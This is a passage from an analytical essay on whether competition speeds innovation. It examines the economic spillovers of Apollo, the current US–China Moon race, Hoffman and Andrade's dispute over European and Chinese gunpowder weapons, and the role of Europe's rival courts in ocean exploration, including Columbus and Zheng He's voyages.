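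The space industries in well-matched places grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to other places and industries, in output, employment and capital, according to Kantor in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study. But the companies grew by hiring more people and buying more equipment. Kantor and Whalley found little evidence that the companies produced more from the same labour and capital. They also found no clear gains for other industries in the same county or for neighbouring counties. The effects were not much larger by the late 1980s and early 1990s, when even slow-spreading technology should have had time to show up.

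They also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output that each dollar of government spending generates. It was about 0.3, so a dollar from NASA added only about 30 cents to local output. A summary by Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the 2023 version put it at 1.6, but neither version shows clear gains in productivity.

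This is strong evidence that Apollo did not make the places around its contractors more inventive. It is weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because a comparison between places can only detect benefits that are larger in some places than in others. If cheaper electronics helped factories in Los Angeles and Cleveland equally, the difference between them would stay the same. Kantor and Whalley also tested whether space work elsewhere in a county's market affected the county's own industries, and found effects close to zero, but that test cannot detect a benefit that reached everyone.

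Their productivity measure has a related weakness because it relies on revenue. A manufacturer that makes twice as many components and sells them at half the price appears to have made no progress, even though falling prices are how most people benefited from better electronics. The study also leaves out work at universities and NASA's own laboratories, which may have involved more basic science, and everything outside manufacturing, such as weather forecasting. For these reasons, the 2023 version describes its estimates as a lower limit on the spillovers.

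Corrado, Grassi and colleagues (2023), in *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity*, tried to estimate the national benefits with a model of the whole American economy from 1960 to 2018. They allowed for the possibility that space work harmed other technology by diverting researchers, but estimated a positive effect, strongest between the late 1960s and early 1980s. In their model, with the effect at its mid-1970s level, an extra dollar of space spending returns about five dollars of output over twenty years.

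That is very different from 30 cents, but the model of Corrado and colleagues doesn't account separately for other kinds of research. If progress in university or commercial computing rose and fell with space production, the model could attribute that progress to space. They acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. Kantor and Whalley have much better evidence of cause and effect, though they measure a narrower set of benefits. A large national gain is possible, but nobody has reliably shown one.

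### What the race brought forward

Kantor says in the interview that the space race combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without necessarily producing new knowledge. If so, most of the benefit would count as earlier arrival in the accounting above.

Integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip, fit this description well. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented them in 1958 and 1959, before Kennedy set the Moon goal. Apollo contributed by buying them while they were still expensive and unproven. Designers chose them for its guidance computer, and Apollo and the Minuteman missile program became the two main early customers. By filling these orders, manufacturers learned to make chips more cheaply and reliably. Economists call this learning by doing, improvement that comes from making or using a technology rather than from planned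 research.

Without a Moon race, the missile programme would still have bought chips, and makers of commercial computers would eventually have wanted them. A reasonable guess is that Apollo brought cheap chips forward by a few years at most. Even that might have been worth an enormous amount, because so much of the later economy depended on them. This is the best argument that Apollo paid for itself, and Kantor and Whalley's method would miss such a widely shared benefit. But the argument requires an estimate of how long the delay would have been without Apollo, and changing that estimate by a year could reverse the conclusion.

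The case that rivalry sped up satellites is weaker. The United States had already scheduled its first satellite for 1958 as part of an international scientific project, so Sputnik is unlikely to have brought it forward much. The armed forces wanted satellites for spying and navigation, and telephone companies wanted them for communication. The race brought more money into the field, but the Moon goal may have slowed some of the most useful work, since Kennedy wanted weather and satellite technology to come second to it.

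Sputnik also helped to pass the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which provided student loans and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Some members of Congress had already wanted federal aid for students, and alarm over the satellite helped them win enough votes. The act cost about $1 billion over four years, a small fraction of what Apollo would cost, and its benefits didn't depend on going to the Moon. It's difficult to say how many scientists it added, because college enrolment was already rising.

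The Moon landing is the most plausible example of something that would not have happened without the race. Nobody has walked there since 1972, even though computers and materials have improved for more than fifty years, which suggests that ordinary motives were not strong enough to justify the cost.

The long gap after Apollo, however, may be partly a result of Apollo, which makes it poor evidence of what would have happened without the programme. Once Americans had landed, no other country could be first, and by Barnhart's reasoning that removed much of the prestige of going. If nobody had landed in 1969, some government might have made the first landing in the 1990s or later at a lower cost. It is safer to conclude that the race probably brought the landing forward by decades.

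### The Soviet side

American histories of the race tend to include only American costs, but the Soviet Union also paid for a Moon programme and got much less from it.

Soviet leaders did not approve a plan to land a cosmonaut until 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. The work was also split between two design bureaus whose chief designers were bitter rivals. One bureau prepared a flight around the Moon, while the other worked on a landing with a giant rocket called the N1. This competition divided the Soviet programme's resources when it was already behind. All four N1 test flights failed between 1969 and 1972, and the government gave up on the rocket in 1974. The landing programme cost roughly 4 billion roubles, according to Russian accounts. Converting that into dollars would be misleading, because Soviet planners set both the prices and the official exchange rate. The race also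 led to deaths on both sides, in the Apollo 1 fire and the crash of Soyuz 1.

Some of the Soviet investment had lasting benefits. Decades later, an American company launched cargo to the space station using stored engines that had been built for an improved N1. Kantor and Whalley cite research by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia finding that the "science cities" the Soviet state founded for space and military work are more productive and innovative today than they would otherwise have been. These gains do little to make up for the Moon programme's failure to land anyone there.

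Robotic exploration shows the two sides' progress more clearly. The Space Review's *Trends in technology development in the US and USSR* compares how long their deep-space probes kept working between 1959 and 1989. On the fitted trends, a Soviet probe lasted about five days in 1959 and an American one about three. But the lifespans of American probes grew by 30.8 per cent a year, against 20.6 per cent for Soviet ones, so the American trend overtook the Soviet one in about 1965.

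This trend can't be used to measure what the rivalry achieved, although it sometimes is, because there is no comparison with a world in which only one country was exploring space. Lifespan is also a crude measure of quality. A probe sent to crash into the Moon finishes its work in days, while one sent to the outer planets needs years to arrive, so part of the trend reflects changing destinations. The American improvement also continued well after the Moon race was over and NASA's budget had shrunk.

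### The new race to the Moon

China and the United States are now both trying to land astronauts on the Moon, and commentators often call this a second space race. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) reports that China aims to land astronauts by 2030. According to China Military's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026), one rocket will launch the lander and another the crew, and the two spacecraft will meet in lunar orbit. In February 2026, Chinese engineers tested the new rocket at low altitude, along with the system that would carry the crew to safety if a launch failed. As of late November, the rocket had not yet made a full test flight and the lander had not flown.

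China's plan for a crewed Moon landing does not look rushed. David (2026), in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*, quotes the programme's deputy chief designer, Wang Xiang, on two rules. Engineers should test whatever they can in Earth orbit, and they should try to fly each mission without a crew before flying it with one.

The third mission of the American programme, Artemis, was supposed to land astronauts on the Moon. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that in late February NASA turned the mission into a test of docking with commercial Moon landers, and that it is now due in mid-2027. NASA (2026) says that the four astronauts will stay in low Earth orbit. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA officials argue that the changes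 improve the chances of a landing in 2028.

There is little sign so far that competition with China has made the Americans faster. NASA once aimed to land astronauts on the Moon by 2024, according to Barnhart, and now aims for 2028. Spending is also far below Apollo's. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by a first landing in 2028, compared with $290 billion for Apollo at the same point, both in 2025 dollars. He describes Artemis's funding as "a casual stroll turned into a jog". NASA's staff more than tripled in the early 1960s, but about a fifth of its employees left in 2025. The Planetary Society's *FY 2027 NASA Historical Budget with Proposed Cut Context* shows that the White House's latest proposal would give the agency its smallest inflation-adjusted budget since 1961.

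Congress does not have to accept that proposal, and it voted extra money for Artemis in 2025. Without the Chinese programme, Artemis might have been slower still. It is even harder to tell whether American plans have sped up China's, because China's target and the reasons for it come from official statements.

Barnhart's theory may explain the weak American response. Sputnik was a shock because it was new, whereas a Chinese landing would repeat something Americans did in 1969. Americans may not feel their standing is at risk until Chinese astronauts are on the Moon, and by then it would be too late to win.

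Artemis also includes a smaller race, between SpaceX and Blue Origin, that doesn't depend on China. Each company is building a lander, and CBS News reports that NASA will not choose between them until tests show which is the obvious choice. Paying for both duplicates work, but the designs differ, so a serious fault in one need not stop the mission.

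## War and gunpowder weapons in Europe and Asia

The rulers of western Europe competed for centuries, mainly by fighting, whereas the space race lasted about twelve years and its two rivals never went to war. By 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun outside Britain, Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land. Many historians attribute this to their muskets, cannon, armed ships and fortresses. That explanation is surprising because guns came from China, and Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman armies all used them skilfully.

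Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), argues that competition alone can't explain Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons, because rulers in much of Asia fought each other too. The usual explanation is that Europe had many competing states while China had one emperor. Hoffman tries to work out which kinds of military rivalry improve weapons and which only produce more fighting.

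### When fighting leads to learning

In Hoffman's model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize, such as territory, trade or glory. A ruler who wants to fight must first pay the fixed cost of setting up an army or navy and a tax system to fund it. He then chooses how much to spend, and his chance of winning is his share of the two rulers' total spending, as in the basic contest described earlier. Hoffman adds a political cost of raising money, which is high for a king who must buy off nobles or put down tax revolts and low for one whose parliament readily votes him funds.

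Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, shows that both rulers will fight if:

P ≥ b(1 + c2/c1)²

Here P is the prize, b is the fixed cost, and c1 and c2 are the political costs of each unit of money, with c2 for the ruler who finds it harder to raise. If they fight, their total spending is:

Total spending = P ÷ (c1 + c2)

The numbers below are invented, with a fixed cost of 10 throughout, but they match the situations Hoffman describes.

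| Situation | Prize | Political costs | Smallest prize worth a war | Outcome | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 100 | 1 and 1 | 40 | War | 50 |
| Unified Japan and China | 100 | 1 and 3 | 160 | No war | 0 |
| Eighteenth-century India | 50 | 2 and 2 | 40 | War | 12.5 |

When the political costs are 1 and 3, the weaker ruler would have a one in four chance of winning, so fighting would bring him 25 on average. Raising the money would cost him 18.75. The remaining 6.25 would not cover the fixed cost of 10, so he does not fight, and the stronger ruler takes the prize unopposed.

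Spending mattered for technology because armies learned in battle which weapons and tactics worked, and losers copied winners. In the model, more spending means more chances to find an improvement. If each unit of spending has a 2 per cent chance of producing one, the chance of at least one improvement is 64 per cent in the European example, 22 per cent in the Indian one and zero where nobody fights. The Europeans and the Indians are both at war in these examples, so how often rulers go to war is a poor guide to how much they learn.

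A difference in size can have the same effect as a difference in political cost. In the European example, if one ruler's country is too small to raise more than 1 unit, he won't fight, because his expected winnings would not cover his costs. If he can raise 2 units, he will fight, but the two rulers together spend only about 14 instead of 50, because the ruler of the larger country can be fairly sure of winning without spending much. Similarly, in the patent races described earlier, both competitors make less effort once one is far ahead.

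Hoffman concludes that gunpowder weapons keep improving only when four conditions hold together. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily, rely on gunpowder weapons instead of older ones, and be able to adopt other people's improvements with little difficulty. He argues that western Europe met all four conditions for centuries and that no other part of Eurasia did.

### Japan, China and India

Japan met the conditions for a while. Its warlords fought each other through much of the sixteenth century, and according to Hoffman they discovered volley fire about twenty years before western Europeans did. In volley fire, rows of soldiers take turns shooting and reloading, so a unit with slow muskets can keep firing almost continuously. But by the early seventeenth century one family of military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, controlled the whole country and had no serious rival at home. Japan had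 also failed in the 1590s to conquer Korea, which China defended. In Hoffman's model, a small country has little reason to challenge a much larger one, and he treats Japan after that war as the smaller country. With no wars to fight, the Japanese largely stopped improving their guns.

China fought often, but Hoffman argues that most of its wars gave it little chance to learn about guns. Its main opponents were mounted nomads from the northern steppe, who moved quickly and had few towns to besiege. He thinks early muskets and cannon were of little use against them, so Chinese emperors had good reason to spend on cavalry and other defences instead.

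India is the best test of the popular argument that competition speeds innovation. After the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, the states that replaced it were constantly at war. They used gunpowder weapons, and anyone with money could buy arms and hire European officers. Yet Hoffman finds that these states adopted improvements from Europe and produced few of their own. He argues that this was because Indian rulers found it hard to raise money and fighting within ruling families made victory less valuable. If he's right, many competing states, frequent wars and an open market in weapons aren't enough to produce much innovation.

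### Cheaper guns and faster fire

*Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) uses old weapon prices to measure progress in Europe. If the price of a cannon falls relative to the cost of the labor, metal and wood that go into it, and its makers face competition, they have probably learned to make more cannon from the same inputs. As a check, Hoffman compared the prices of weapons with those of civilian goods that needed similar materials and skills but whose production changed little. He used spades for England and lathing nails, which hold the thin strips of wood behind plaster, for France.

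| Weapon | Period | Productivity growth per year, from input costs | Productivity growth per year, against spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
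| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8% |

Most of these rates are very high for the time. Before industrialisation, productivity in large parts of the economy rarely grew by more than 0.1 per cent a year over long periods, though in English farming it grew by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The productivity of French gunfounders grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1463 and 1785, so by the end they could make almost seven times as much artillery from the same inputs. At 0.1 per cent a year, they could have made only about 1.4 times as much.

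The individual figures are uncertain. The fastest growth rate, for English artillery, is based on ten prices over 57 years, and the estimate for English muskets relative to spades is based on seven. French cannon prices fell partly because of a switch from bronze to cast iron, which was cheaper but made guns heavier. Hoffman calculates that results this high would be unlikely if productivity had typically grown by 0.4 per cent a year or less. But he treats the seven comparisons with spades and nails as independent, even though all the French ones use the same nail prices and all the English ones use the same spade prices.

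The figures may also be too low. They don't reflect improvements in quality, such as the change from the matchlock, which a soldier fired with a burning cord, to the much more convenient flintlock. They also leave out ships, where Hoffman thinks Europe's advantage was probably greatest. His separate estimates show that the firepower of English warships grew fast too.

The French infantry shows how much quality mattered. Around 1600, a soldier with a matchlock could fire about once a minute, and half the attempts failed. Only about four in ten infantrymen had guns, and the rest carried pikes to protect them from cavalry. The average was 0.2 successful shots per soldier per minute. By 1700, flintlocks misfired less often, and bayonets had replaced pikes, so everyone could carry a gun. By 1750, better ramrods and paper cartridges had raised the rate of fire to three shots a minute, and the average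 had risen tenfold to two successful shots per soldier per minute. A series of small changes in equipment and organisation had raised output per soldier by about 1.5 per cent a year for 150 years.

Hoffman's comparison with Asia relies more on tax records and counts of wars. Between 1500 and 1799, China was at war with foreign enemies in 56 per cent of years, slightly more than France or England. Without wars against nomads, the Chinese figure falls to 3 per cent. In 1776 the Chinese state collected about 8 grams of silver per person in taxes, compared with about 61 in France and 180 in England. Silver bought more in China, but probably not nearly enough to close the gap.

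### China's long parity

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2016), Tonio Andrade agrees with Hoffman that fighting improves weapons but rejects much of Hoffman's account of China. Andrade, a historian who uses both Chinese and Western sources, argues that Chinese military technology matched or surpassed Europe's until the late seventeenth century, except for a short period around 1500. In *Ways of War*, he puts the end of parity later, well into the eighteenth century.

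In Andrade's account, Chinese innovation came in waves that followed the frequency of war. The gun developed in the thirteenth century, while several large states were fighting over what is now China. Guns improved quickly again from about 1350 to 1450, as the Ming dynasty won power and defended it. In the fifteenth century, Ming armies had more gunners than England, France and Burgundy had soldiers of any kind. The hundred years after about 1450 were more peaceful, and China fell behind for about fifty of them.

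China quickly caught up with Portuguese gunmaking. In *The Age of Gunpowder*, Bryan (2016) describes Andrade's account of two battles off China's southern coast. In 1521, Portuguese ships with powerful guns held off a larger Chinese fleet. When they returned in 1522, the Chinese had much better cannon and defeated them. Andrade thinks the Chinese commander had probably hired people who could cast Portuguese-style guns. Officials sent captured guns 1,500 miles north to Beijing, where workshops were making similar ones by the following year and soon produced thousands.

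War and innovation were both frequent again from about 1550 until 1683. The Chinese general Qi Jiguang, who fought pirates on the coast, armed a large share of his infantry with muskets and had described volley fire by 1560, about forty years before the technique seems to have appeared in Europe. Gunmakers combined Chinese designs with Portuguese, Japanese and Turkish ones.

The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, became so powerful that it had no serious enemies left. Andrade calls the years from about 1760 to 1839 the Great Qing Peace and finds less warfare in them than in any other period of China's imperial history. China's army deteriorated while European states kept fighting. When Britain attacked in the First Opium War of 1839–42, it won easily.

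These waves are better evidence that war and innovation are linked than a simple comparison of Europe with China, because China's geography, writing and government differed from Europe's much more than they changed between 1450 and 1550. But there are only a few waves, and China's recovery in the 1520s came during one of the quieter periods. Two small battles and the sight of a better gun were enough to start it, so contact with a foreign rival may have mattered as much as the amount of fighting.

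### Where Hoffman and Andrade disagree

The two historians disagree most directly about whether guns were useful against nomads. Andrade points to many campaigns, from the fourteenth century to the eighteenth, in which Chinese armies used guns successfully against mounted enemies. Chinese officials designed shorter guns that soldiers could fire faster or use on horseback. If guns were useful on the steppe, Hoffman has no reason to leave out the wars against nomads, and with them counted, China was at war about as often as the European powers.

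Andrade also objects that Hoffman generally leaves out civil wars and campaigns against rebels and pirates. In China these conflicts were often enormous, and some of the country's fastest innovation happened during them. It is hard to defend a count that includes a war between two small European states but excludes one between two Chinese armies of several hundred thousand men. Counting these conflicts would make China's record before 1683 look more like Europe's, leaving Hoffman less of a difference to explain.

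Hoffman's claims about distance and prices are weak too. He argues that improvements spread more easily among Europe's small states than across a large empire, but the Portuguese guns reached Beijing within about a year. He also argues that guns cost more in China, but Andrade notes that this claim rests on two prices from a single source in northern China, at a time when war had made guns scarce. Hoffman's European price series can show that weapon making improved quickly in Europe, but without a Chinese series for comparison, they can't show that it improved faster than in China.

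Andrade suggests that the frequency of war might explain the whole pattern without Hoffman's extra conditions. That explanation would be close to the popular one, in which rivalry drives progress and peace ends it.

In *The Age of Gunpowder*, a review of Andrade's book, Vries (2017) objects to the book's claim of parity because the seventeenth-century battles between Europeans and Asians were skirmishes. They never involved more than a couple of hundred Europeans, who were usually outnumbered. In two of them, Korean musketeers did much of the fighting. The Qing victory over the Zunghars of Central Asia in the 1750s is also weak evidence of Qing strength, since the entire Zunghar population was about 600,000.

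Vries adds that from the seventeenth century onwards, military knowledge flowed only from Europe to China. Hoffman makes a similar point about Asia in general. Rulers from the Middle East to East Asia hired European gunmakers and officers, and a Chinese emperor made Jesuit missionaries help with his cannon. Venetians decided to melt down the Ottoman guns captured at Lepanto because the metal was so poor. A country can copy foreign weapons and still fight as well as their inventors, as the Chinese did in 1522. But if China had been inventing as much as Europe, Europeans would probably have copied something in return.

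It is also debatable how peaceful the Great Qing Peace was. Qing armies invaded Burma four times between 1765 and 1769 and failed each time. A war in the western borderlands that ended in 1776 took more than 200,000 troops, and a rebellion from 1796 to 1805 cost about 120 million taels, the silver unit of account. Andrade claims only that these years were peaceful by Chinese standards. Still, as Vries points out, even the defeats led to no reforms, so a lack of fighting can't be the whole explanation.

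Hoffman's model explains this better. Wars on the edge of an empire don't necessarily threaten its survival, and a government with little revenue can't do much about the weaknesses they reveal. Vries also stresses how little revenue the Qing state collected as a share of the economy. Britain, by contrast, faced opponents of similar strength and could raise the money to outspend them. Eloranta (2016), in a review of Hoffman's book, thinks Hoffman should have paid more attention to borrowing, because being able to borrow cheaply from its own merchants gave Britain a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century.

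Innovation in Europe after 1815 is also hard to explain by the frequency of war. The major powers fought each other much less over the following century, yet their weapons improved faster than ever. Hoffman argues that they still competed for military advantage but increasingly did so through research, which let them improve weapons without using them. According to Bryan, Andrade credits Europe's experimental science as well as war, and notes that Chinese reformers after the Opium War lacked precision tools such as lathes, "machines that make machines".

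Better evidence from India could do the most to narrow the disagreement, because the two theories make different predictions about it. India's constant wars should have produced rapid innovation if war is enough, but not if rulers must also be able to raise large sums cheaply. Hoffman finds little innovation there, while Andrade thinks there was probably a good deal but says the question needs further research. The claim that rivalry needs a well-funded state to produce innovation is therefore plausible but unproven.

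### What the wars cost

By Hoffman's figures, the major European powers spent 40 to 80 per cent of their government budgets on war, at least nine times NASA's peak share of the US federal budget. In Britain, military spending was about 12 per cent of the economy in the 1780s. These figures exclude the people armies killed and the farms and towns they destroyed.

Rivals' improvements cancelled out much of what rulers bought with this money. If France and Austria both fire ten times as fast, neither is more likely to win than before, but more soldiers may die. The improvements did give Europeans an advantage over people who had not made them, but the conquerors' gains in land and trade came largely at others' expense. Andrade adds that most of the land Europeans held in 1800 was in the Americas, where disease played a vital part in the conquest, so better weapons only partly explain those gains.

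Japan's guns stagnated for more than two centuries, but its people avoided the wars and war taxes that Europeans had to bear, and Hoffman judges that they were better off for it. The risk was that other countries would keep improving their weapons. Andrade draws this lesson from China, whose long dominance left it vulnerable to countries that had fought more often. Peace under one strong ruler can therefore benefit the population for generations and still end badly if a foreign rival arrives.

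Some economic historians argue that Europe's wars also helped start the Industrial Revolution. Hoffman checked the careers of 79 important British inventors of the period and found that 13 per cent had some connection with the military. That is roughly the share expected by chance, since the military made up about 12 per cent of the economy. Ironmakers did benefit from orders for cannon and anchors, but iron accounted for less than 4 per cent of Britain's productivity growth between 1780 and 1860. Textiles accounted for about ten times as much, and textile inventors had almost no military connections.

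Robert Allen and others argue that Britain's naval victories contributed to industrialisation indirectly. The victories won Britain a large share of Europe's overseas trade, which made its cities grow and its wages rise, and high wages gave inventors a reason to replace workers with machines. Using Allen's model, Hoffman estimated that without that trade, British wages in 1800 would have been back at their 1700 level, and industrialisation might have come 50 or 100 years later. If that is right, the value of industrialising earlier would be enormous.

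Whether the rivalry started an industrial revolution may also have depended on who won. In the same model, if France had captured as much trade as Britain did, French wages would have risen by only 2 per cent, because France had nearly three times as many people to share the benefit.

Hoffman doubts Allen's argument. He argues that high wages don't always lead to labour-saving inventions, and that if higher pay had set Britain apart, French workers should have moved there. Instead, skilled British mechanics moved to France. He thinks Britain's advantage was its skilled workers and political institutions, and he cites a statistical study that finds no direct effect of war on European growth after accounting for trade and institutions. That study is weaker evidence against Allen than it looks, because Allen claims that war helped Britain by winning it trade, and a comparison that holds trade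 constant would miss that benefit.

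## Ocean exploration and China's withdrawal from the sea

A continent with several independent rulers can benefit from its divisions even without war, because an explorer turned away by one ruler can ask another. The geographer Jared Diamond makes this argument in *How to Get Rich* with the story of Christopher Columbus, who wanted ships to reach Asia by sailing west. In Diamond's account, Columbus was refused in Italy, France, Portugal and Spain before succeeding on his seventh attempt. Diamond explains that "Europe was fragmented, so Columbus had many different chances".

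Diamond contrasts this with China. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming emperors sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He through Southeast Asia and across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. The first fleet had 255 ships and about 27,800 men, while Columbus crossed the Atlantic with three ships and about 90 men. Diamond argues that the voyages stopped, and China lost its tradition of building ocean-going ships, because one emperor thought the voyages were a waste of money and nobody else in China could continue them.

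### Columbus's refusals

Columbus took his plan to sail west to Asia to King John II of Portugal in 1484, and the king's experts advised against it. They were right about the geography. Columbus thought Japan was about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, and the real distance is more than 10,000. His crews would have starved before reaching Asia if they had not come to the Americas first.

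Experts in Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom, rejected the plan too. But Castile had more reason than Portugal to gamble, because it had no promising route to Asia. Portugal had one after its captain Bartolomeu Dias rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488. In the race models described earlier, a follower keeps competing if it has some chance of leaping ahead, and a western route offered Castile that chance. Early in 1492 the royal finance official Luis de Santángel persuaded Queen Isabella and King Ferdinand to change their minds, and he put up a large part of the money himself.

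Columbus may also have needed a second court partly to get better terms. He asked for noble titles and a tenth of the riches he found, and Isabella and Ferdinand agreed. John II was not opposed to sailing west, since a few years after refusing Columbus he licensed two other men to look for land in the Atlantic. There is no evidence that they ever sailed.

Other explorers moved between courts in the same way. The Venetian John Cabot looked for support in Spain and Portugal before sailing to North America for England in 1497. The Portuguese king turned down Ferdinand Magellan, who then sailed from Spain in 1519 on the expedition that first circled the world. These are all famous successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often a second court backed a plan that deserved its first refusal.

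Columbus's voyage probably brought the European discovery of the Americas forward by less than a decade. In 1500 a Portuguese fleet bound for India swung so far west into the Atlantic that it reached Brazil. If Castile had refused Columbus again, this fleet might well have reached the Americas anyway. The more important comparison is with a Europe under a single ruler, who could have stopped both Castilian and Portuguese voyages.

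### What more courts change

Suppose each court has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a project. With one court, the project goes ahead 20 per cent of the time. With several courts that decide independently:

Chance that at least one accepts = 1 − (chance that each refuses)^(number of courts)

For five courts, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

Courts that consult the same books and experts do not decide independently. If all five followed the same advice half the time, the chance would fall to about 44 per cent. The advisers in Portugal and Castile both doubted Columbus's figures, so their refusals were probably linked. A single court can also reconsider, as Castile did.

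Having several courts makes an even bigger difference to whether exploration continues. If each new ruler has a 30 per cent chance of ending overseas voyages, exploration has a 30 per cent chance of stopping under a single empire but only about a 0.2 per cent chance under five independent rulers, because all five would have to end their voyages.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. Suppose courts judge projects fairly well, so that each backs a good one half the time and a harmful one only 5 per cent of the time.

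| Independent courts | Chance that someone backs a good project | Chance that someone backs a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, going from one court to five is worthwhile unless the damage from a harmful project is more than about 2.7 times the benefit from a good one. Going from five courts to ten raises the chance of a good project by only 3 percentage points and the chance of a harmful one by about 18.

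Diamond also thinks that a region can have too many states, and points to India, which was more divided than Europe but less inventive. The table suggests a possible reason for this, though Diamond doesn't give it. The table also depends on the assumption that everyone agrees which projects are harmful, but Columbus's voyage was a great success for Castile and a catastrophe for the people already living in the Caribbean.

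### Why the treasure fleets stopped

Three successive emperors changed China's policy on the voyages. The Yongle emperor, who started them, suspended them in 1421 and spent the money on campaigns against the Mongols. His son cancelled them on the day he took the throne in 1424. Yongle's grandson then ordered a seventh voyage, which returned in July 1433, and no later emperor sent another. Diamond dates the end of the voyages to a new emperor's accession in 1432, but no emperor came to the throne that year.

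Each of these decisions applied to the whole empire, which supports Diamond's main point. But China had a rival in the Mongols, and competing with them on land took money away from the voyages, so the voyages did not end for lack of a rival.

Oregon State University's *Inscriptions of Zheng He, 1431* describes the voyages' aims as projecting Ming power and establishing tributary relationships, in which foreign rulers sent gifts and acknowledged the emperor's superiority. The fleets were not mainly searching for new lands, and they mostly used routes that Asian merchants already knew. Diamond's suggestion that they were close to rounding Africa and colonising Europe is therefore an exaggeration.

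Wade (2004), in *The Zheng He Voyages*, argues that the voyages were one of three ways the Yongle emperor expanded southwards, along with colonising Yunnan, now in south-western China, and invading Vietnam. This differs from the many Chinese accounts that present Zheng He as an envoy of peace. The fleet fought when it met resistance. In 1407 it killed about 5,000 men from a pirate force in Sumatra, and in 1411 it captured a king in Ceylon and took him to China.

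No other navy came close to China's, so the size of its fleets is evidence against the view that governments pay for prestige only when a rival frightens them, as Congress did with Apollo. However, the Yongle emperor had a domestic reason to want foreign rulers to recognise him, because he had taken the throne from his nephew in a coup.

The Chinese kept building ocean-going ships after the voyages ended. The founder of the Ming dynasty had banned private overseas trade in the fourteenth century, but the ban was hard to enforce. Wade's *Xuan-de*, a translation from the court's official records, contains an order of 24 July 1433, two days after the last fleet returned to Beijing. The emperor complains in the order that officials, soldiers and civilians "have frequently built ocean-going ships" and sailed abroad by pretending to be on court business. He promises half of an offender's family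 property to the first person to report a violation.

China had ended state support for long voyages, but its merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia, often illegally. In 1567 the court legalised private voyages from a port in Fujian, and Chinese merchants were soon supplying silk and porcelain to the Spanish in Manila. European rulers, meanwhile, were giving their own merchants charters, loans and warships.

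### What Europe's rivals added and withheld

Portuguese sailors made much of the early progress in ocean navigation. They explored the African coast and returned in caravels, small ships with triangular sails that could travel fairly close to the wind. Near the equator they lost sight of the Pole Star, which northern sailors used to work out their latitude. In the 1480s John II sent the astronomer José Vizinho to the Gulf of Guinea to measure the height of the Sun, as part of an effort to give sailors another way to find it.

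It's not clear how much of this progress came from rivalry. Castile had agreed by treaty in 1479 to leave the Guinea trade to Portugal, and Dias's voyage came almost a decade later. This exclusive right may have encouraged Portugal to explore because it could expect to keep what it found, much as a patent can encourage a firm to invest.

The later competitors added improvements. From the early sixteenth century, Spanish officials in Seville examined pilots and kept a master chart, which they corrected as ships returned. Dutch shipbuilders developed the fluyt, a cheap cargo ship that needed only a small crew. In 1611, a Dutch captain found a much faster route to Java by using the strong westerly winds of the southern Indian Ocean. In England, Edward Wright published the mathematics that sailors needed to use Mercator's map projection, on which a constant compass course is a straight line.

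Much of this knowledge spread between rivals. Richard Eden's English translation of a leading Spanish navigation manual appeared in 1561. Jan Huygen van Linschoten, a Dutchman who had worked for the Portuguese archbishop in Goa, published Portuguese sailing directions in the 1590s, just as Dutch merchants were sending their first fleets to Asia.

Portugal and Spain tried to keep navigational knowledge from their rivals by treating their best charts as state secrets. In 1502, an agent of the Duke of Ferrara smuggled a copy of a Portuguese world map out of Lisbon. European states often could not communicate freely about navigation, so latecomers had to steal what their rivals knew or rediscover it. This is an exception to Diamond's argument that competition helped Europe because its states could communicate freely.

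Rivalry with foreign powers could also reduce competition within a country. Several Dutch companies sent ships to Asia in the 1590s, and their competition raised the price of spices there and lowered it in the Netherlands. In 1602 the Dutch government merged them into one company with a monopoly on the trade, partly so that it could fight Spain and Portugal more effectively.

Spain and Portugal divided the world outside Europe between them. According to the extracts in the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*, they drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Portugal taking the east and Spain the west. Neither could send ships to the other's side to explore, trade or conquer, and each had to hand over any land it found there by accident.

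By the earlier arithmetic, this left an explorer with one court to ask on each side of the line instead of two. But the agreement probably prevented some fighting and gave Spain a strong reason to look for the western route that Magellan found. Other countries never accepted it. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* recounts that Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. The line was hard to locate at sea because sailors could not yet measure longitude reliably.

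### How closed was China?

The most famous evidence that China felt no need of the outside world comes from the British envoy Lord Macartney's visit to the Qianlong emperor in 1793. The Qing dynasty had long restricted European merchants who came by sea to a single port, Canton (now Guangzhou). Macartney requested changes, and the emperor refused. In *Letter to George III, 1793*, Qianlong wrote that China had "no use for your country's manufactures" and lacked nothing within its borders.

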